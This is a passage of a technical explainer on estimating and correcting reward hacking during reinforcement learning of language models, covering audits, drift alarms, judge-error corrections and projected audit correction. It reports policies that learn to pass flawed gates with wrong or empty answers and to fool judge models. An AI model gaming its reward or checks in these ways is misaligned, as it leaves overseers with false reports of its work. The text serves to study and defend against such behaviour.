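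The developer should first identify the tricks that work widely, then repair the flaws they exploit, starting with the most frequent. Error counts alone can be misleading. In Li and colleagues' experiment, repairs that removed equal numbers of errors led to accuracies 38 points apart. After each repair, the developer should confirm that known correct solutions still pass and that the trick now fails.

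### Weaknesses the reference policy almost never reaches

This procedure can find only tricks that appear in the samples from the reference policy. A trick that appears once in a million outputs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples. A training run as long as DeepSeek's, with five million answers, would produce it about five times even if its probability never changed.

Fuzzing and attacks can find weaknesses in a classifier or judge because they don't depend on the policy's usual outputs. A developer can then judge whether the policy might reach a weakness by calculating the probability that the reference policy gives to the exact output that exploits it, as Kwa and colleagues did for the gibberish that fooled a reward model. This can underestimate the danger, because the same trick may have thousands of wordings.

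Testing before training will probably miss some weaknesses. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged across 114 environment repositories during the training run, even though the environments had been audited before launch. Some fixes were for broken tasks rather than gate errors. In other environments, the policy could find the answer in places such as the code's version history. The audits continued throughout training, using the policy's latest outputs.

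## How many of the outputs that passed are actually bad?

Tests before training will miss some weaknesses, so during training a developer also needs to estimate $q$, the share of bad outputs among those the gate passes from the current policy. In the running example, $q$ starts at 1 in 901, or about 0.11%.

### What the training log can't reveal

A developer can record every prompt, output and verdict in a training run, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what anyone can learn from this record alone. They assume that the gate stays fixed, that it never rejects a correct output, and that its verdicts are the only information about correctness. Under these assumptions, every rejected output is bad, but an accepted one could be good or bad.

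An alarm that depends only on the training log goes off equally often whether or not some accepted outputs are bad. Two training runs can have the same gate and starting policy, but with every accepted output correct in one and some bad in the other. With the same random draws, the policy produces the same outputs, the gate accepts the same ones, and the update is the same. This holds at every step, so the two logs are identical. An alarm that catches bad passes 90% of the time therefore also raises a false alarm 90% of the time when there are none.

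Even a developer who knows that some passes are bad can't identify which ones from the log alone. If every accepted output's label were swapped between good and bad, the log would stay the same. A method that uses only the log would therefore give the same answers before and after the swap, and any answer that was right before would be wrong after. In at least one of the two cases, the method is wrong about at least half of the accepted outputs.

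*Selective control* means making bad passes rarer without making correct outputs rarer. An update that does this under one labeling does the opposite if the "bad" and "correct" labels are swapped, so no rule based only on the log can guarantee selective control. A KL penalty can't guarantee it either, because it depends only on the policy and the reference policy.

These results rule out a guarantee for every possible task, but a method may still work on a particular one. Knowing something about the task also helps. When Tiwari and colleagues' policy answered every problem with the same empty sentence, a person reading the log would have seen at once that it had solved nothing, by using knowledge of mathematics that the log doesn't contain.

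### Drift alarms

The log does show how far the policy has moved from an earlier one, which developers often track using KL divergence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that KL divergence doesn't measure what a change means. For example, a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little effect on its total divergence.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests a more sensitive alarm on the word game Wordle. The author logged 2,000 games by an honest policy, a small language model that chose its guesses from 156 words. Each game then got a weight $w_i$, which is how many times more likely a new policy would be to make the same guesses. If the new policy plays very differently, a few games carry nearly all the weight. The *effective sample size* measures this, and the usual formula, as a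 fraction of the $n$ logged games, is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i w_i^2}$$

A value of 1 means the new policy plays exactly like the old one, and a value near 0 means the log contains almost nothing like the new policy's play.

| New policy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Honest, trained with slightly different settings | 0.64 |
| Trained on a flawed reward but never learned to exploit it | 0.48 |
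| Honest and better at the game | 0.03 |
| Three policies that exploited the flawed reward | 0.00 |

The alarm caught all three cheating policies, but it would also have gone off for the policy that had improved without cheating. In a later comparison of the cheating policies with an honest one whose weights varied as much, none of six diagnostics responded specifically to cheating.

Another signal looked more promising: the share of guesses that the honest policy would make only through random exploration. This share was at most 5% for honest policies and 15–16% for cheating ones, but it was also 12% for a policy that was merely bad at the game. The author calls this a candidate pattern because no test included a policy that cheats with guesses the honest policy often makes.

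All of these results come from single runs, and the cheating policies were artificial. Seven attempts to produce cheating through reinforcement learning failed, even after the author made the flawed reward much easier to exploit and removed the KL penalty, so the author trained the model to imitate a scripted cheater. One of the resulting policies solved 64.5% of games, up from 53%, and a developer who tracked only that number would have considered it an improvement. But a score that also rewards solving quickly fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

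A developer can therefore use a drift alarm to decide when to look more closely, but needs trusted labels to determine whether the change is good or bad.

### Auditing a random sample

The simplest way to estimate $q$ is to draw passes at random from the current policy and check them with a slower, trusted method. If the bad share is $q$, the probability of finding no bad output among $n$ passes is $(1-q)^n$. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of $q$ that would make such a result only 5% likely:

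$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 passes contain no bad output, the bad share is therefore below about 1%. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. Finding one or two bad outputs raises the limit:

| Bad outputs found | Upper limit, 300 passes | Upper limit, 3,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |

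An audit can miss bad outputs that passed. In the running example, an audit of 300 passes would find no bad outputs 72% of the time. If 1% of passes were bad, a training run with 2.5 million passes would reward 25,000 bad outputs.

When bad outputs are rare, the trusted method's errors can account for most of the failures the audit reports. If it wrongly fails 1% of good outputs, the audit's estimate of the bad share in the running example will be about 1.1%, about ten times the true value. Rechecking every reported failure, as Zhang did with his larger test suite, can correct this, but it doesn't recover the bad outputs that the audit missed.

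The limits also depend on choosing the passes at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what the labels establish by themselves from what random sampling adds. If an auditor checks 300 of 10,000 passes and finds them all good, the labels alone don't rule out that the other 9,700, or 97% of the passes, are all bad. Random sampling lowers that limit to about 1%, but checking the 300 shortest outputs wouldn't.

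### Sampling where failures are more likely

A *stratified* audit divides the passes into groups, samples each group at random and weights the results by group size. If group $j$ contains a fraction $\pi_j$ of all passes and the audit finds a bad share of $\hat q_j$ in it, the overall estimate is

$$\hat q = \sum_j \pi_j\,\hat q_j$$

For example, a quick screen might mark 500 of 10,000 passed outputs as suspicious. Suppose 10% of the suspicious outputs and 0.1% of the others are bad, which is about 0.6% overall. A random audit of 500 passed outputs would find about three bad ones. Auditing 250 from each group would find about 25, and would estimate the overall rate as precisely as a random audit of about 1,300.

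Stratifying is much less useful for proving that the bad share is low. The audit will probably find no bad outputs among the 250 unsuspicious passes, which only shows that their bad share is below 1.2%. Since these make up 95% of all passes, the upper limit on the overall bad share can't fall much below 1.2%.

The weights are essential when an audit oversamples suspicious outputs. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a panel of language models to label 3,000 of 46,479 translated passages, deliberately including many that looked risky. The panel found major errors in 6.9% of the sample, but weighting each group by its size gave an estimate of 2.9%, with an interval from 2.3% to 3.5%. Of the 500 riskiest passages, 140 (28%) had major errors. The full set contained an estimated 1,363 passages with major errors, so auditing only those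 500 would have missed about 90% of them.

A developer can also audit each output with its own probability $\rho_i$ and count each bad output found as $1/\rho_i$ bad outputs. This estimate is right on average, but it can be very unstable. If an auditor finds a bad output that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being audited, it counts as 1,000. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood gave a similar warning about their own weighted estimate.

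*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this problem in experiments with rare failures. When the samples covered the failures poorly, weighted estimates were usually far below the true rate, but far above it when one rare failure happened to appear. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most targets.

Another approach is to search for failures while the model is writing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activations to identify unfinished outputs that seem likely to fail, and regularly shift sampling toward them. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. But the method needs an early sign of the failure, and a developer may not have one for a trick nobody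 has seen before.

### Correcting a second judge for its own errors

When trusted labels are too expensive to collect in large numbers, a second judge can check every pass. Its flag rate isn't the bad share, because it misses some bad outputs and flags some good ones. Suppose it catches a fraction $s$ of the bad passes and clears a fraction $c$ of the good ones. The share it flags is then

$$f = q\,s + (1-q)(1-c)$$

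and solving for $q$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from epidemiology:

$$\hat q = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

The denominator is Youden's index $J$ for the second judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for judge models.

Suppose the second judge flags 4% of passes, catches 80% of bad outputs and clears 98% of good ones. The estimated bad share is $0.02/0.78$, or 2.6%. Out of 1,000 passes, about 26 are bad. The judge flags 40, but only about half of those are bad.

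Suppose the developer measured the 80% catch rate on ordinary bad outputs, but the judge catches only 40% of the bad outputs that passed the first gate. With the same 4% flag rate, the bad share is $0.02/0.38$, or 5.3%. A lower catch rate is likely even before training, because outputs that fool one judge tend to fool others, as Zhou's experiments showed. Training can lower it further. In Wong and colleagues' coding runs, even judges not used in training lost about a third of their accuracy.

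In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on which model's answers it grades. On biology questions from a public test, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for one language model's answers and 0.09 for another's. On math questions, the values were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A policy before and after training may differ as much as two separate models, so a developer has to measure $s$ and $c$ on current passes.

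A judge that misses most failures can have a very low flag rate even when many outputs are bad. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge for AI agents that handle transactions caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The paper estimates that if such a judge flagged 10% of outputs, the true failure rate might be between 29% and 56%. It presents this range only as an illustration, because it measured the catch rate on failure patterns, not individual outputs.

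When bad outputs are rare, the estimate depends even more on the false-alarm rate, $1-c$. If the judge in the example passes 96% of good outputs instead of 98%, false alarms alone account for the 4% flag rate and the estimate drops to zero. With a flag rate below 4%, the estimate would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. Its classifier had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 labeled cases, or 3.2%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from below 1% to about 9%.

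Measuring a false-alarm rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 good outputs with trusted labels. A direct audit of 3,000 passes would estimate a bad share of 2.6% at least as precisely as the correction would, without the second judge. The correction therefore saves labels mainly when the judge almost never raises false alarms or when bad outputs are common. Reusing old measurements of the judge could also save labels, but that is safe only if the judge's accuracy hasn't changed.

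### Combining a few trusted labels with many cheap ones

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from an audit and uses the second judge only to make the result more precise. Let $Z$ be 1 for a bad pass and 0 for a good one, and let $g$ be 1 if the second judge flags the pass and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

$$\hat q = \text{mean}_{\text{audited}}(Z) + \lambda\left[\text{mean}_{\text{all}}(g) - \text{mean}_{\text{audited}}(g)\right]$$

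where $\lambda$ sets how much to rely on the judge. The bracket corrects for luck in choosing the audited sample. Suppose the judge flags 4% of 100,000 passes. An audit of 1,000 random passes finds that 2.5% are bad, and the judge had flagged 3.8% of them. The audited sample contains slightly fewer flagged passes than usual, so it probably contains slightly fewer bad ones as well. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate rises from 2.5% to 2.6%.

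*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable $\lambda$ makes it at least as precise as the audit alone. The developer doesn't need to know $s$ or $c$, because they can learn from the audited passes how the judge's flags relate to the truth for the current policy. In Fiedler's simulations, this method remained more reliable than the Rogan–Gladen estimator when the judge was poor.

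The gain depends on how good the judge is. The table assumes that the judge reads very many passing outputs and that $\lambda$ is set to its best value.

| Bad outputs caught | Good outputs cleared | True bad share | 1,000 trusted labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98% | 5.3% | 1,230 |
| 80% | 98% | 2.6% | 1,660 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 2.6% | about 11,000 |

If the judge misses most of the bad outputs that passed the first check, the developer gains very little, but the estimate is still sound. This method is therefore safer than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the policy may have learned to produce bad outputs that pass both judges.

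Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve the problem of an audit that finds no bad outputs. The usual formula for its margin of error is unreliable in that case, and the limit of $3/n$ is a safer guide. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume a fixed plan for choosing what to label. Auditors who choose outputs to label because they look suspicious need a version designed for that, or should keep those labels separate from the random sample.

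### When to audit, and how to weight the results

An audit measures the share of passing outputs that are bad only for the policy that wrote them. In the unmonitored coding runs of *Steering RL Training*, the ratio of cheats to correct answers rose from about 0.4% to more than 100% within 80 to 100 steps. If the ratio grew at a steady rate, it doubled every 10 to 13 steps, so a developer who audited every 50 steps could see the bad share rise from under 1% to nearly 10% between two audits.

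The measured accuracy of a second judge or monitor also goes out of date, and this may happen even if the policy never cheats. In Wong and colleagues' run where the policy never cheated, a developer who still used the probe's original catch rate at the end would have underestimated any cheating by almost half.

The chance of setting at least one limit too low also grows with the number of audits. If a developer runs 20 audits and each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, that chance can reach 64%. To have 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold, the developer needs about 600 clean passes per audit, instead of 300, to support a limit of 1%.

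With sequential tests, a developer doesn't have to fix the number of audits in advance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes tests that a developer can check continuously without raising the overall rate of false alarms, even if the outputs keep changing and some true labels arrive late. The tests raise an alarm only when a chosen measure of harm increases, not whenever the outputs change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines this approach with predicted labels, which are easier to get than true ones.

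Both papers track average harm since monitoring began, which can hide a recent change. If none of the passed outputs are bad for 300 steps and then 10% are bad for 30 steps, the running average is only 0.9%. A training run can change faster than a deployed model, so a developer should also look at each recent audit separately.

Once an audit finds a trick, developers can use saved outputs to find when it began, then return to a version of the policy from before that point. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AI agents that located the start of a trick in three training runs. The agents sampled outputs from across the run, identified a suspicious pattern, found one point before it appeared and one after, and narrowed the gap between them. They succeeded mostly with visible patterns such as repeated words or templates,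 and the paper warns that subtler tricks may need stronger checks.

The bad share counts every pass equally, but training doesn't. To measure how much of the reward signal goes to bad outputs, a developer can weight each pass by its advantage $A_i$:

$$q_{\text{train}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{bad passes}} A_i}{\sum_{\text{all passes}} A_i}$$

Suppose a batch is split into groups of 16 outputs, and 1,000 outputs pass. Of these, 25 are the only pass in their group, and 10 of the 25 are bad. The other 975 come from groups where 15 outputs passed, and 10 of those 975 are bad. Only 2% of the passes are bad, but these 20 receive 12% of the total weight when each pass is weighted by its advantage. Auditing a sample of passes chosen in proportion to their advantages estimates the 12% figure directly.

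### Using audit labels to correct training

Audit labels provide the correctness information that the log lacks, so they can also make selective control possible. Moya and colleagues propose *projected audit correction*, which adjusts each training update to make bad passes less likely.

Let $g$ be the direction in parameter space that raises the pass rate fastest, and $h$ the direction that raises the probability of bad passes fastest. The simplest correction is to subtract some of $h$ from the update. But correct outputs depend on the same parameters, so this can make them less likely as well. The method therefore first removes the part of $h$ that points along $g$:

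$$v = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

For a small enough step, subtracting $v$ doesn't change how fast the pass rate grows. Every pass is either good or bad, so whatever probability the correction takes from bad passes goes to good ones.

The developer can estimate $h$ by auditing only some of the passes. If the developer audits each pass with probability $\rho$, weighting every bad pass found by $1/\rho$ gives the right direction on average. A single batch can still give a poor estimate, especially if $\rho$ is small.

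Moya and colleagues tested the method on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary training had taught the same small model to pass the gate with wrong answers. Each run used only 320 sampled answers. The table shows averages over five seeds on test prompts.

| Training method | Correct answers | Bad answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% |
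| Subtracting $h$, all passes audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Subtracting $h$, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Subtracting $v$, all passes audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Subtracting $v$, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The projected method needed an average of 72 audits per run when auditing a quarter of the passes, compared with 293 when auditing all of them. The partial-audit result is more useful, because a developer who can audit every pass could simply train on the true reward.

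Nearly all of the final improvement came from the audits, since subtracting $h$ directly, without the projection, worked about as well in the end. The projection mainly made learning faster. Under full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on the bad share during training:

$$q(t) \le q_\infty + \left(q(0) - q_\infty\right)e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad q_\infty = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

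Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction, $\kappa$ measures how effectively it can separate bad passes from good ones, and $D$ is an upper limit on how strongly ordinary training favors bad passes. The limit on the bad share moves from its starting value toward $q_\infty$, which depends on the balance between the correction and ordinary training's preference for bad passes. The proof requires exact gradients, accurate labels and audits that cover all the bad passes the policy might write. It also assumes that the gate never rejects a correct output. If the gate did reject some correct outputs, the policy might write fewer of them, so total correctness could fall even as the correction reduced bad passes.

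The experiment doesn't test rare misses. More than half of the passes were already bad at the start, so the audits found examples immediately. At the running example's rate of 1 in 901, an audit of 72 passes would find a bad one only about 8% of the time, and without at least one, the method has no direction to subtract.

Targeted audits may help correct training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the reward came from the policy's own majority vote, and the developers obtained trusted labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented collapse when the developers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. A developer may therefore want some targeted audits as well as random ones to measure the share of passing outputs that are bad.

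Once audit labels influence the updates, the audit is effectively part of the reward. If the auditor is a judge model that misses some kinds of bad output, the policy can learn to produce those too, and the measured share of bad outputs will fall whether or not the true share does. The random audits should therefore use a check that has no influence on training.
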